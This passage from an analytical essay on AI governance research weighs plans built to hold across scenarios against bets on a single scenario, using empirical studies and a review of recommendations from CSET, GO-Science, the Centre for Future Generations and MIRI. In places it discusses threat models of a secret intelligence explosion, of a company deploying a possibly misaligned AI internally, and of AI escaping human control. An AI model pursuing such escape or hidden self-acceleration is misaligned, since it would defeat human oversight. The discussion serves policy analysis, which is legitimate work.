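On average, each expert moved about two of 13 choices away from specific projects. Phadnis and colleagues report that this change is very unlikely to be chance, but their test treats all 351 choices as independent, even though only 27 people made them. The totals would look almost the same if four experts had abandoned specific projects for every kind of infrastructure and nobody else had moved. The studies also had no control group, because the agencies wanted everyone's advice. The experts might have shifted towards flexible options after any day of discussion with colleagues, especially as the questionnaire indicated how flexible each option was.

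This gives modest support to the first part of the charge, that advice which must suit every scenario becomes generic. An agency that allocates money to ports without naming any projects has put off the decision, which may be a sensible way to run a budget. A researcher who recommends only "investment in oversight" has written something close to our generic list. But half of the choices still went to specific projects after a full day of scenarios. The experts also chose from options that someone else had written, so the study doesn't show whether people who think about several futures *write* vaguer plans.

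The other two studies tested confidence. Advocates of scenario planning often hope it will correct overconfidence, but the early laboratory results were contradictory. As Phadnis and colleagues recount, Schoemaker found in 1993 that MBA students gave wider ranges around their forecasts after using scenarios. Kuhn and Sniezek found in 1996 that psychology undergraduates became more confident than a control group about quantities such as Chicago's murder rate and the world's population. In 2013, Meissner and Wulf found that scenarios reduced framing bias, the tendency to choose differently when the same options are worded differently. Participants also rated their own decisions more highly.

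Among the transport experts, average confidence barely changed. At an ocean port, where they judged 15 investments, it was 81.1% before the workshop and 81.4% after, though they had changed their recommendation or their confidence in 69% of cases. Results from a state transport department were similar. Increases in confidence seem to have offset decreases. Nobody could check whether the experts' judgments had improved, since the investments were meant to serve the next 30 years. AI governance has the same difficulty. A scenario exercise may change many researchers' minds about takeoff speeds, but that doesn't show that their views are more accurate.

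### Scenarios against forecasts

In *Testing the Scenario Hypothesis*, Gong, Lempert and colleagues (2017) compared two groups of participants who recommended a strategy for managing a fishery, with several objectives and a great deal of uncertainty. Both groups used software that encouraged them to explore many options. According to the Columbia Climate School's project description of the same name, the study compared tools that present best-estimate probabilities with tools that present alternative scenarios.

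The two groups explored the options in similar ways, but people who saw scenarios were significantly more likely than people who saw forecasts to choose strategies that performed well over the full range of uncertainties. Gong and colleagues attribute this largely to scenario users' attention to worst-case futures.

Whether that is an improvement depends on the options and the probabilities. Someone who ignores an unlikely disaster when managing a fishery that could collapse makes the same mistake as the village by the lake. But the scenario users' habit would lead our researcher to choose the generic list, which has the lowest expected value of her four invented projects. She is also considering only four topics, whereas the scenario users had many strategies to explore, as people do in Robust Decision Making.

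The experiment also measured a recommendation for one decision, which is far from a change in policy. *Looking back on looking forward*, a review for the European Environment Agency, lists reasons why well-made scenarios had no effect, including irrelevant information, a lack of support from key people and a poor fit with the organisation that was supposed to use them. These problems would affect a robust plan and a bet equally.

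### A morning in one future

The morning sessions in the transport studies are more relevant to someone who bets on one scenario. After discussing a single scenario, the experts at the port changed 71% of their judgments. Of their changes on investments that their group had found useful in its scenario, 63% were favourable, compared with 47% of all changes. Of their changes on investments that the group had found wasteful, 69% were unfavourable, compared with 53% of all changes.

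The questionnaire asked what the agency should do over the next 30 years, whatever happened, yet spending a morning on one scenario shifted the experts' advice. This link is partly built into the study, because the groups' own votes determined which investments counted as useful. Even so, the result fits the AI Futures Project's warning that writers come to overrate the futures they have imagined in detail.

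Montgomery and Nelson (2020), in *The Rise of the Futurists*, a Brookings paper on security scenarios involving AI, give two reasons this happens. People anchor on the first scenario they consider and adjust too little afterwards. They also commit the conjunction fallacy, judging a detailed story more likely than a simple one, although every added condition makes it less likely. Montgomery and Nelson cite the claim that 90% of RAND's nuclear war scenarios in 1960 assumed a surprise attack on the United States, a very unlikely event. They think planners who use several scenarios may still anchor on one.

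This gives our researcher a reason to write down her probabilities before she starts on the emergency plan. Six months later, she will know a fast takeoff in great detail and may well think it more likely than before, even without new evidence. She has more reason to be careful if she was certain from the start. At the port, experts who were completely certain of a judgment changed it only 37% of the time after the morning session, about half the overall rate. Phadnis and colleagues note that this may be partly an artefact, since someone who is already certain can't become more so.

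A policy's robustness also depends on which scenarios planners consider. Montgomery and Nelson advised planners to avoid "heroic assumptions" about technology, such as the assumption that humankind will soon reach the "singularity", a point of runaway technological change. Planners who followed this advice in 2020 would have left out an intelligence explosion, so any policy they called robust would have been robust only across slower futures.

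### Specialists after the Soviet collapse

Evidence on whether specialists outperform generalists was as contradictory as the evidence on confidence. Specialists know their subject deeply but can run out of new ideas, while generalists know each subject less well but can borrow ideas from elsewhere. Teodoridis, Bikard and Vakili (2019), in *Creativity at the Knowledge Frontier*, argued that which group does better depends on how fast the subject is changing. Specialists should be the first to understand and use new results when these arrive quickly, but generalists should have the advantage when few arrive.

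This is hard to test by comparing fast fields with slow ones, because a field may be moving fast because its specialists are good. Teodoridis and colleagues needed a field that sped up for some outside reason, and found one in theoretical mathematics. The Soviet government had largely prevented its mathematicians from travelling, publishing abroad or working with foreigners. When the system collapsed, which Teodoridis and colleagues date to 1989, decades of Soviet results became available to everyone else. Soviet mathematicians had contributed far more to some subfields, such as integral equations and Fourier analysis, than to others, so those subfields sped up much more, for reasons that had little to do with the people already working on them elsewhere.

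Teodoridis and colleagues followed the publications of 6,358 non-Soviet mathematicians from 1980 to 2000. They defined specialists as those who had published in only one of the 33 subfields before the Soviet collapse, and generalists as those in the top 10% for the spread of their work across subfields. They calculated how much more or less specialists' output changed after 1989 than generalists' output did, then compared that difference between the most affected areas and the rest. They measured output in two ways, by counting papers and by counting each paper as one plus its later citations.

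| Change after the collapse | Papers | Papers weighted by citations |
|---|---|---|
| Specialists relative to generalists, slower areas | −8% | −22% |
| Specialists relative to generalists, faster areas | about +26% | about +43% |
| Generalists in faster areas relative to generalists in slower ones | −23% | −37% |
| Specialists in faster areas relative to specialists in slower ones | +5% | +16% |

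The figures in the second row combine two estimates by Teodoridis and colleagues. The researchers report gains of 37% in papers and 83% in citation-weighted papers, but measure them relative to the slower areas, where specialists had fallen behind. The 5% in the last row is too small to distinguish from chance.

The design is much stronger than that of the transport studies. The differences between the groups didn't begin before 1989. They persisted when Teodoridis and colleagues compared 2,038 specialists with 2,038 generalists who had similar earlier records. They also persisted among mathematicians in Japan, where no one has documented immigration of Soviet mathematicians, so competition for jobs probably doesn't explain them.

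However, the gap in the faster areas opened mainly because generalists did worse. One reason may be that fewer mathematicians wanted to work with them. Generalists had 31% fewer collaborators in faster areas than in slower ones, while specialists had 18% more. Someone who wants a successful career in a fast-moving field should therefore specialise. But the field benefits less than she does, because some of her success comes from collaborators and attention that would otherwise have gone to someone else.

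The Soviet results added to what specialists already knew, so this finding may not apply to every rapid change in AI governance, where researchers have to keep up with new models, laws and incidents. Teodoridis and colleagues warn that specialists may lose their advantage in a scientific revolution, which overturns what they know. An expert on testing AI models before release would probably benefit if AI companies suddenly published their internal test results, but she might not benefit from a fast takeoff in which companies mostly used their best models internally and never released them. The finding therefore favours specialists more clearly in the years before a takeoff, when knowledge accumulates quickly, than during one.

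Teodoridis and colleagues defined specialists by subject, which is different from betting on a scenario. Someone who writes only about fast takeoff may need to cover emergency law, information security and international relations, and would count as a generalist by this measure, while someone who has spent ten years on inspection regimes is a specialist even if her work applies to every takeoff speed. The study's result is therefore a reason to know one subject well, but not a reason for or against assuming one scenario.

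Even the generalists in the study were fairly narrow. A mathematician who had published half her papers in each of two subfields would barely have qualified as one. We can therefore learn little from the result about the generalist in our model field, who reads everyone's plans and looks for conflicts between them. Her colleagues might rarely cite her even if she made all their work more useful to officials. Citations are a reasonable measure of how useful mathematicians' work is, because they write mainly for other mathematicians, but many of the people our researcher hopes to influence will never publish a paper that could cite her.

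### How often risky research pays

Foster, Rzhetsky and Evans (2013), in *Tradition and Innovation in Scientists' Research Strategies*, measured what scientists gain by taking risks. They analyzed 6.5 million abstracts in biomedical chemistry and treated two chemicals as linked once they had appeared in the same paper. Later papers could repeat a known link, make a new link between known chemicals, or introduce a chemical new to the literature, which they called a jump. Between 1983 and 2008, 85.8% of the links in published papers were repeats, 12.4% were new links between known chemicals, and 1.8% were jumps.

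These proportions hardly changed over the 25 years, although opportunities for new work grew. Possible new links outnumbered known ones by 22 to 1 in 1983 and by 188 to 1 in 2008. Biomedical chemists seem to have behaved rather like the simulated followers who circled along each other's trails. Many of the possible links were surely worthless, so this doesn't prove that the chemists divided their labour badly, but Foster and colleagues doubt that scientists took full advantage of the worthwhile ones.

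In a classification of whole papers, those that only repeated known links received 8.4 citations on average within three years, compared with 11.0 for papers with new links and 12.9 for papers with new chemicals. A scientist who wants as many citations as possible should therefore attempt a new link only if it is at least 76% as likely to succeed as a repeat (8.4 ÷ 11.0), and a jump to a new chemical only if it is at least 65% as likely. For example, if four in five repeats led to a paper, a little over half of the jumps would need to.

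Foster and colleagues concluded that conservative work probably receives more citations on average, because they thought risky projects were unlikely to succeed often enough to match it. Their data show how many citations successful risky projects receive but not how often risky projects succeed, because failed projects don't produce papers. A researcher deciding whether to take a risk most needs to know that success rate.

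To explain why anyone takes these risks, Foster and colleagues looked at 7,594 winners of 137 prizes in biology, medicine and chemistry. In the 30 years before their prizes, the winners had introduced new chemicals, and new links within established clusters of chemicals, more often than other scientists. Foster and colleagues infer that scientists occasionally gamble on extraordinary success. But the comparison can't include people who took the same gambles and never published the results, so it has the same weakness as Ord's examples of long projects that paid off.

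These numbers are a reason not to assume that bets have higher expected value. The average successful jump received 54% more citations than the average repeat. Suppose that a bet on a fast takeoff was worth 54% more than a robust project if the takeoff happened and, like the emergency plan, kept 18% of its value if it didn't. The takeoff would need a probability of about 57% for the bet to have the higher expected value. In the invented table, 9% was enough, because the emergency plan was worth four times as much as the generic list in a fast takeoff. The charge that robust work is worth less therefore depends on bets being worth several times as much in the scenario they target. We can't tell from citations whether they are, because an emergency plan that a government uses in a crisis might be worth hundreds of ordinary papers, and its citation count would reflect very little of that.

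The risks also differ. A chemist whose risky experiment fails has nothing to publish. A governance researcher who bets on a fast takeoff can publish her emergency plan long before anyone knows whether the takeoff will be fast. While that scenario is in the news, a colleague preparing for a slow takeoff may be taking the bigger professional risk.

UChicago Medicine's *Scientific research is conservative but could be accelerated, analysis finds* (2015) reports two ways Evans has suggested to encourage risky work. Funders could reward a whole group, as Bell Labs once did, or support individual scientists regardless of project, so that they can spread risk across their own work. Group rewards suit a field in which specialists are meant to cover different scenarios, since a specialist whose scenario never occurs would share in the group's success. Individual support might free our researcher to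 work on an unfashionable scenario.

### What it costs to change subject

In the earlier calculations, our researcher lost nothing by switching projects when the evidence changed. Hill, Yin and colleagues, in *The pivot penalty in research* (2025), found that the impact of new work falls steeply as researchers move further from their previous work. Their data covered 25.8 million papers and 1.7 million patents from 1970 to 2015. According to Academica's *We must address the “pivot penalty” that affects researchers exploring new fields*, a digest of a *Nature* editorial, the penalty affects researchers at every career stage and has grown over time.

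The COVID-19 pandemic is the nearest thing in their data to a takeoff, since many researchers changed subject at once in response to an emergency. Nature Asia's (2025) summary of the study reports that papers on COVID-19 generally had a high impact because people urgently wanted information, but that the impact was lower the further researchers had moved from their earlier work. If a fast takeoff begins, research on it will probably be in great demand, and the most useful people will be those already working on something close to it. This supports having at least some specialists in place before the emergency.

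These are correlations, and researchers who move far from their earlier work may differ from those who stay close to it. The Unjournal publishes evaluations of research. In its *Evaluation 1 of "Adaptability and the Pivot Penalty in Science and Technology"* (2025), the evaluator praises the data but thinks that the timing of rewards or changes in journals' preferences might explain some of the pattern, and that Hill and colleagues explored the benefits of pivoting too little.

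People who change fields early don't seem to escape the penalty. *The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots*, a preprint from March 2026, reports that applicants from other disciplines were at a disadvantage in admissions to doctoral programmes, and that those who enrolled were less likely to graduate and no more likely to achieve exceptional impact. A recommendation from someone who had published in the new discipline seemed to remove about three-quarters of the disadvantage in admissions. A newcomer to AI governance from law or economics might similarly benefit from a co-author who already works in the field.

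A penalty like this reduces the value of switching but doesn't eliminate it. In the earlier example, the researcher averaged 5.9 if she could move from the emergency plan to institution-building halfway through, and 5.1 if she never switched. If changing projects reduced the value of her institution-building by 30%, she would average about 5.4. Staying with the emergency plan would be better only if switching reduced that value by more than about half.

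How much she would lose probably depends on how far she has to move. A lawyer who has been drafting emergency powers can draft the statute for an inspectorate without leaving her subject. If she has to start designing technical tests for AI models, she will be competing with people who have done it for years. She can therefore protect herself against a wrong forecast by choosing a first project on a subject she would still want to work on in a different scenario.

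## What AI governance recommendations look like when they must hold in every scenario

The transport studies couldn't show whether people who plan for many futures write vaguer advice. To find out, we have to look at the advice they have published. Four questions help to separate a recommendation that an official could act on from one that she could only agree with:

1. Does it name an actor who has to do something?
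2. Does it give a trigger or threshold, so that the actor knows when to act or which AI systems it covers?
3. Does it state a cost?
4. Would any camp in the debate reject it?

The first three questions measure how specific the advice is. The fourth checks for a warning sign, because advice that everyone accepts has often left out whatever people disagree about. It doesn't measure quality, since many rejected proposals are bad and some uncontroversial advice is excellent. Scoring takes judgement, so two careful readers would probably differ on a few entries.

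### Six points that both camps accepted

*Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, a joint essay published in Asterisk in November 2025, is a natural first test because it was written to identify actions that are "sensible in any possible future world". It came from a two-day workshop at CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, where people from both camps tried and failed to find strong disagreements about the near future. Nicholas Carlini, who brought the group together, wrote a first draft, and the two sides rewrote it until they were satisfied that it represented their views. Five of its eleven points are mostly forecasts, and the other six concern policy.

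| Shared policy point | Actor? | Trigger or threshold? | Cost? | Would a camp reject it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment is unsolved, so fund research on it and keep other defences | No | No | No | No |
| Current AI must not control critical systems | No | Partly | No | No |
| Require transparency, auditing and reporting | Yes | Partly | No | Yes |
| Build technical expertise in government | Yes | No | No | No |
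| Help AI to spread through the economy | Partly | No | No | Possibly |
| Watch for a secret intelligence explosion | Yes | Partly | No | No |

None of the six points includes a cost. The most specific point, on transparency, would require developers of the most advanced AI to disclose their safety measures and publish detailed reports on why they believe their systems are safe. Independent auditors would evaluate the systems during and at the end of training. Whistleblowers would have stronger protection, and "safe harbours" would let independent researchers test systems without fear of legal action. A legislator could start drafting from this, and some US states now have similar transparency laws. She would still have to decide which developers are covered, what auditors may see, who pays them and what happens when a company fails an audit. This is also the only point that would clearly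 meet organised opposition, from people who think AI companies should face no mandatory rules.

The point about critical systems lists what it covers, including data centres, nuclear weapons and government decision-making, but not who would enforce it. The point about alignment (training AI systems to behave in line with people's values and expectations) lists promising lines of research but doesn't specify how much to spend on them or who should spend it.

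The last point is the most surprising, because Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who hold the gradual view, don't expect an intelligence explosion. They think bottlenecks such as a shortage of real-world data would probably prevent one. They still agreed that rapid progress in secret would be dangerous, and that information should flow quickly out of the companies. The essay lists the kinds of information: capability trends, the guidelines that companies try to instil in their models, methods of alignment and control, and safety incidents. But it gives no measure of "rapid" and no advice to a government that finds an explosion under way, so our researcher's emergency plan would start with those gaps.

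Each side also gave something up. The *AI 2027* group thinks solving alignment is extremely important for "strong AGI", which the essay defines roughly as AI that can do virtually everything people can do, faster and cheaper. They expect other controls to fail as systems become superhuman. Narayanan and Kapoor consider alignment helpful but expect to rely heavily on other controls. In their guide to AI as Normal Technology, they write that achieving control without alignment "doesn't even seem particularly hard". The shared text recommends both alignment and other controls but doesn't address how to divide the money between them. It also omits the pause between the United States and China that the *AI 2027* group had been planning for its next scenario.

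Narayanan and Kapoor want policymakers to worry less about how fast AI is developed and concentrate on its deployment. They are working on specific reforms to the institutions that slow adoption, and cite air traffic control, which still runs on mid-20th-century technology, as an example of the problem. The joint essay reduces this to the view that the spread of AI is "generally good".

Agreement was also easier than it looks, because the essay covers only the next few years, and the two sides make mostly the same forecasts for that period. Both expect that strong AGI probably won't arrive before 2029, though the *AI 2027* group agreed to this "only barely", and both expect the world to look much the same at the start of that year. Their agreement therefore doesn't show that the recommendations would hold in a fast takeoff.

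#### How the points had aged by late 2026

Recommendations on auditing became the most detailed. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) is a long paper on third-party assessment of leading AI companies' safety and security practices. Its contributors came from more than two dozen organisations, including universities, groups that test AI models, a safety certification company and think tanks. Each worked on one or more sections, so they may not all endorse the whole paper. Even so, auditing still attracted a broad group of people after it had grown from one item on many people's lists into specialised work.

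The advice to build government expertise is generic, but the US government has largely not followed it and still needs it. The Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, surveyed 111 national security experts between late April and mid-July 2026. According to Cybersecurity Dive, a key finding was that the US government cannot verify what leading AI companies claim. The experts also worried that relying on the industry's expertise leaves the government open to capture by the companies it oversees. The White House has issued an executive order on early government access to frontier models, but TechTarget's *MIT study warns of major AI risk* describes that access as voluntary.

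This also weakens the point about secret intelligence explosions. A government that can't check a company's claims can't tell whether the company's AI is doing the company's research, so telling the government to be "on the lookout" achieves little until it has the staff and access to check.

Both sides predicted that until strong AGI arrives, AI will mostly be a tool that can't operate autonomously for long periods. The Government Office for Science reported in June 2026 that, by the measurements of the research group METR, the best models could complete software tasks that take a person about 12 hours, with a success rate of around 50%. That covers only one kind of task at a low standard of reliability, but it casts some doubt on this forecast. None of the six policy points needs revision as a result, partly because they contain so few details that could go out of date.

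#### Why a middle position is hard to hold

Before the joint essay appeared, Narayanan and Kapoor explained why they distrust compromises between the two views. They argue that each view is a coherent account of how technology changes society, with its own vocabulary, assumptions and standards of evidence. Someone who combines parts of each may end up with an "internally inconsistent hodgepodge". They add that if they are wrong, they are more likely to be wrong "wholesale" than slightly. By this reasoning, a recommendation aimed halfway between the two futures could fail in both.

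They think common ground on policy matters more than common ground on beliefs. Even the relatively easy measures that both sides accept will be a huge challenge in practice, and if governments can't manage those, there is little hope for the radical measures that people worried about imminent superintelligence want. This is a good reply to anyone who dismisses the six points as obvious, because governments often fail to do obvious things.

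Their account also raises a problem for testing advice against scenarios. When people from the *AI 2027* group ask them to describe 2035 or 2045, Narayanan and Kapoor decline, because they think detailed scenario forecasting is meaningful only within the other worldview. The slow scenario in a set may therefore be one that no believer in slow progress would have written. A researcher whose advice works in that scenario has tested it against what scenario writers think the gradual view implies.

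### Advice for all five futures and advice for one

The Government Office for Science lists seven findings that recur across most or all of its five scenarios. They include expectations that AI capabilities will keep increasing, that a few companies will continue to dominate the most advanced AI, and that without government intervention AI could cause serious and possibly existential harm. None is a recommendation, and the Office says it doesn't intend them as "policy prescription". It also left UK policy out of the scenarios so that departments could test their own policies.

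In a case study that the Office published with its five scenarios, the Department of Health and Social Care used only three. It dropped the two in which AI progress slows and treated highly capable AI as a baseline assumption, because its strategic question was how the health system would deploy and govern such AI, regardless of doubts about whether it would exist. Staff then extended each remaining scenario further into the future, interviewed clinicians, regulators and academics, and looked for actions that would hold up in all three. The department had to give up some robustness to make the exercise useful for decisions. Its plans were not tested against a future in which progress stalls, although the Office expects AI to be substantially better than today's even then.

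Policy advice can lose its detail when it has to hold in every scenario. Suppose the department wants to build its services on *open-weight* models, whose parameters anyone can download, so that it doesn't depend on one American company. In the Office's Open Frontier scenario, these models nearly match the best closed ones and cost little, so the policy does well, though the department may come to depend on Chinese suppliers. In Transformation Economy, they trail by about 18 months. In Take-Off, notable developers have stopped releasing them. Advice that has to suit all three might be to "maintain access to capable models from several suppliers", which leaves out most of what the department needed to decide.

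A conditional version would keep the detail. The department could build on open-weight models while they trail closed ones by less than a year, and start negotiating access to closed models if the gap grows beyond that. The one-year threshold is invented, but this advice specifies who should act and when, and it works tolerably in all three scenarios.

#### The Centre for Future Generations

The Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, built its five scenarios by varying whether AI research automates itself or progress plateaus, and whether one actor or many control the most advanced AI. Each scenario has two endings. Four of the centre's five takeaways describe risks or trends, such as the possibility that AI will accelerate its own progress or centralise power. The fifth, which is closest to advice, is that keeping AI's benefits requires resilience in cybersecurity, economic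 structures, information ecosystems and institutions, and that open-weight models in particular need strong defences against misuse, but it doesn't specify who should act, at what threshold or at what price.

The scenarios themselves include many precise policy measures. In the ending "Decentralised mayhem", a research collective strips the safeguards from an open-weight model, and criminals use the results to attack small companies and municipal governments. The United States, the European Union and China then hastily ban the open publication of any model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. In another scenario, "Big AI", a series of deepfake crises pushes the United States towards restricting open models, and a few companies consolidate their control over the market.

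These are events in a story, and the Centre doesn't recommend them. But they show why a ban on open models couldn't appear among the common takeaways, since it is an emergency remedy in one future and helps to create the problem in another. The Centre wrote both the stories and the takeaways and had no rival camp to satisfy, so the loss of detail seems to come mainly from the number of scenarios. This is about the clearest evidence that advice becomes generic when it must hold in every scenario.

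Precise recommendations have a drawback too, because they can quickly become outdated. In the Plateau scenario, which contains the "Decentralised mayhem" ending, the largest public models already use well over 10²⁷ operations by mid-2026. A precautionary threshold of 10²⁶ operations, written in 2025, would soon have covered far more models than the few it was meant for.

The choice of scenarios also affects what looks robust. The Centre for Future Generations started with 25 factors, reduced them to nine yes-or-no questions, and discarded many of the 512 possible combinations as inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant. It left out futures in which powerful open-weight models exist and nobody misuses them on a large scale. The Centre says it thought misuse was more relevant to policy, though it didn't consider these futures unlikely. Caution about open models will therefore look more robust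 across the five scenarios than across all the futures the Centre considers plausible.

#### Questions sorted by scenario

Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, organised their work differently. They belong to the technical governance team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit in Berkeley that expects superhuman AI to cause human extinction by default. They list about 400 research questions, grouped under four scenarios for how governments respond to advanced AI:

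- In *Off Switch and Halt*, countries build the means to stop dangerous AI development and eventually use them.
- In *US National Project*, the US government races to build advanced AI and control its development worldwide.
- *Light-Touch* resembles the present, with private companies in the lead and little government intervention.
- In *Threat of Sabotage*, countries keep AI progress slow by threatening to sabotage one another's projects.

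Barnett and Scher want the first of these and call the other three "reckless and dangerous", but they wrote questions for all four. For the national project, they ask how the United States could bring other countries' AI projects into its own, and how the project could recognise that its strategy had become too dangerous. An answer to the second question would tell officials when to switch plans. A separate group of questions is useful in most futures, such as how much computing power the most advanced AI will need and how viable it is to govern AI by controlling access to that power. Barnett and Scher also tag some questions as best suited to government or to AI companies, and mark others as too vague to be projects yet.

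In the Light-Touch scenario, Barnett and Scher ask how companies can protect their models strongly against theft. The Threat of Sabotage scenario is stable only if security is strong enough to keep the models from terrorists but weak enough for rival states to see and sabotage each other's projects. Better security at AI developers, one of the "no regret" measures on Jack Clark's list, holds in both scenarios only if nobody specifies how much better, because beyond a certain level it would undermine the stability of Threat of Sabotage.

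Robust advice is usually vague, but Barnett and Scher's central recommendation, an Off Switch, is a partial exception. It is the technical, legal and institutional capacity to halt dangerous AI projects worldwide, and governments could build it without deciding to use it. They argue that people who doubt that AI will escape human control should want it too, since the monitoring it requires would also help against terrorism and the spread of dangerous capabilities. They acknowledge that a government could abuse it for authoritarian ends. People who want the United States to win an AI race would be wary of it, and if AI never becomes dangerous, it would be an expensive precaution.

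| Recommendation or measure | Intended for | Actor? | Trigger or threshold? | Cost? | Would a camp reject it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Build resilience (Centre for Future Generations) | All five scenarios | No | No | No | No |
| Ban open publication above 10²⁶ operations (event in one of the Centre's stories) | One ending | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes |
| Build an Off Switch (Barnett and Scher) | Most futures | Partly | Partly | Yes | Yes |
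| US–China pause before AI outperforms human programmers (AI Futures Project) | One scenario | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes |

The measures written for one future score higher on the first three questions, but each has a camp that would reject it. Four rows from three organisations are too few to establish a rule, and specific proposals may attract opponents simply because people can see what they involve. The Off Switch falls between the extremes because it is an *ability* to act. Much of its detail would still apply in a different scenario, but the decision to use it would depend on the scenario.

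Delaney, Kostylew and colleagues find in *Strategic Visions in AI Governance* that which policy objectives someone should pursue "depends greatly" on their view of how the world could safely reach powerful AI.

### What the experts agreed on

Surveys show what a much larger group will accept. For *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance*, Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) invited 92 experts from AI companies, universities and civil society, and 51 replied in April and May 2023. The experts rated up to 50 statements about what companies trying to build AGI should do, on a scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". A majority agreed with 49 of the 50, and on average 85% agreed with each statement. Five measures each had 98% agreement: risk assessments before release, evaluations for dangerous capabilities, third-party audits, restrictions on how people may use the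 models, and "red teaming", or deliberately trying to make a system misbehave.

| What the companies should do | Mean rating |
|---|---|
| Evaluate models for dangerous capabilities | 1.9 |
| Commission third-party audits of models | 1.8 |
| Pause development if they find dangerous capabilities | 1.6 |
| Register large training runs with a state body | 1.1 |
| Treat internal deployment like external deployment | 1.0 |
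| Notify a state body before deployment | 0.9 |
| Avoid sudden jumps in capability | 0.6 |
| Notify other AI companies before deployment | 0.4 |

Support was strongest for examining a model and generally weaker for actions that might follow, such as notifying a government or holding back a model far more capable than its competitors. A pause was the exception and won broad support, but Schuett and colleagues note that what companies should do when they find dangerous capabilities remained an open question. The statements most relevant to a secret intelligence explosion, on internal deployment and on notifying the state, are in the lower half of the table.

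Schuett and colleagues suspect that abstract wording raised agreement, which they see as an advantage because others can make the popular practices concrete later. They deliberately didn't specify, for example, which state body should register training runs. But they found somewhat weaker support for particular release strategies, such as releasing a model in stages, and suspected that those statements were too general. The right strategy depends on context, which the statements didn't include. Abstract wording may therefore increase agreement on aims but reduce it on methods, where statements that specify when a method applies might do better.

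The survey format made it easy to agree. The experts gave 2,285 ratings in all, and the median respondent finished in 11 minutes, or about 15 seconds per rating. Nobody had to rank the measures or give one up to get another. When Schuett and colleagues asked what was missing, respondents suggested another 50 practices, only two of which came from more than one person. Some of this variety was inevitable because the obvious candidates were already on the list, but it suggests that the consensus doesn't extend very far beyond the 50 listed items.

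In late 2022, Max Räuker and Michael Aird invited 229 people with knowledge of the field to take Rethink Priorities' *Survey on intermediate goals in AI governance*, published in March 2023, and 107 replied. Respondents said how they would feel about funding for each of 53 goals, when they expected transformative AI, how likely they thought an existential catastrophe was, and what overall plan they favoured. Their answers could be used to check whether support for a goal depends on when a person expects transformative AI, which is close to a direct test of robustness. But Räuker and Aird kept the results in a separate folder under a sharing policy, so their public post gives no levels of support.

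Experts in later surveys have mostly endorsed the same kinds of measure. In *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024), the leading measures had more than 60% agreement among experts in each of four areas of risk. The experts also chose these measures most often when asked for their preferred combination, which is a stricter test than approval because a combination leaves some measures out. They emphasised external scrutiny, proactive evaluation and transparency. In *Expert Survey* (2025), which covered research into AI reliability and security, 52 of 53 respondents rated at least one line of technical research as both important and tractable, though not necessarily the same one.

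The 2026 surveys found more agreement about the problem than about the remedy. The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) surveyed 350 foreign policy experts about the world in 2035. They disagreed about almost everything, but more than 80% expected AI governance to be fragmented, and only 5% expected domestic institutions such as regulators and courts to keep pace with AI. The national security experts in the Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* lacked confidence in existing or proposed measures.

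By 2026, policymakers would have learned very little from another endorsement of evaluation and auditing. Our researcher's generic list would have been more useful in 2022, when Räuker and Aird were still trying to find out which goals people supported. Working out how a government without enough experts could check a company's audit would now be more useful.

A proposal can also be unpopular with one camp but popular with the public. In June 2026, the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* reported a poll that asked 1,007 likely US voters to choose between policies. Mandatory safety and security standards beat every alternative. The result needs some caution because the Institute campaigns on AI policy and wrote the options, and voters aren't experts. But it suggests that a researcher who drops a measure because one camp objects may be giving that camp more weight than the public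 would.

### Proposals that collapse in one scenario

The AI Futures Project made almost the opposite complaint in October 2025, arguing that many proposals are too vague because nobody has worked through even one future in which they would help. Its post on scenario scrutiny gives several examples of proposals that sound sensible until someone works through what would happen next.

One is retraining. Displaced workers moved into new jobs in earlier waves of automation, so a government might plan to pay for training again. If AI automates all knowledge work, office workers might move to manual jobs or to jobs in which customers want a human. But it is unclear how many such jobs there are, or how soon automated researchers would solve robotics and allow robots to fill the manual ones. The group concludes that retraining is a bad proposal for that future, because AI could also do the jobs that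 people are supposed to move into.

Another example is the aim of beating China to AGI. The group quotes the writer Gwern, who asks what the United States would do with a one-year lead after China had declared a national emergency and started its own race. The United States might sabotage the Chinese programme, sell China a licence or just enjoy the economic growth, and people who want to "win the race" rarely say which. A third example is an international safety agreement whose designers forget that each country would look for a way out of it.

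The group's fourth example is legal liability, which would make AI developers pay for the harm their systems cause. In the *AI 2027* scenario, a leading American company uses an AI internally to speed up its research fiftyfold, without knowing whether the AI is aligned. A Chinese competitor is two months behind. If the company continues, it may lose control of the AI, and if it stops, it gives up its lead. The group doesn't see how a liability law would change that decision.

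The post concedes that liability might prevent harm in other futures, such as those where the main danger is criminal misuse, and that a marginal measure needn't solve the whole problem. For such measures, it suggests imagining a scenario in which the measure makes a difference, then asking how likely that scenario is and how much one had to distort one's expectations to reach it.

Most of these proposals fail in a fast takeoff but could succeed in other scenarios. In the Government Office for Science's Augmented Growth scenario, humans stay involved in most tasks and many new roles appear in integrating and overseeing AI, so retraining would be very sensible. People often recommend retraining for any future because it has worked before. When the group wrote down a specific future, it found that this advice had assumed gradual change. A proposal can therefore look robust only because nobody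 has specified the scenarios. This is a more damaging problem for defenders of robust research than blandness.

Asking the same questions of the joint essay reveals a gap. Suppose that independent auditors inspect the company in *AI 2027* during training, as the essay recommends, and report that its AI may be misaligned while its competitor is still two months behind. The essay's six points don't specify who decides whether the company must stop. The auditors' report is valuable because it better informs that decision, but a government that had adopted all six points would still need a plan for this situation.

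The group lists several weaknesses of scenario scrutiny: readers may argue about details that don't matter, busy officials may not read a story at all, and a writer can become more confident while remaining confused about whatever she skipped. One commenter on the post objected to its assumption that countries follow their incentives, citing recent tariffs as an example of leaders acting on whim or pride. The group treats the test as a minimum standard, like requiring a construction firm to submit a blueprint with its bid. The blueprint doesn't win the contract, but it makes an unworkable building easier to spot.

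### Agreement without shared reasons

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein coined the term *incompletely theorised agreement* for cases when people agree on what to do without agreeing on why. Charlotte Stix and Matthijs Maas applied the idea to AI policy in 2021. They argued that people worried about AI's present harms and people worried about its long-term risks could support some of the same policies without first settling their deeper disagreements.

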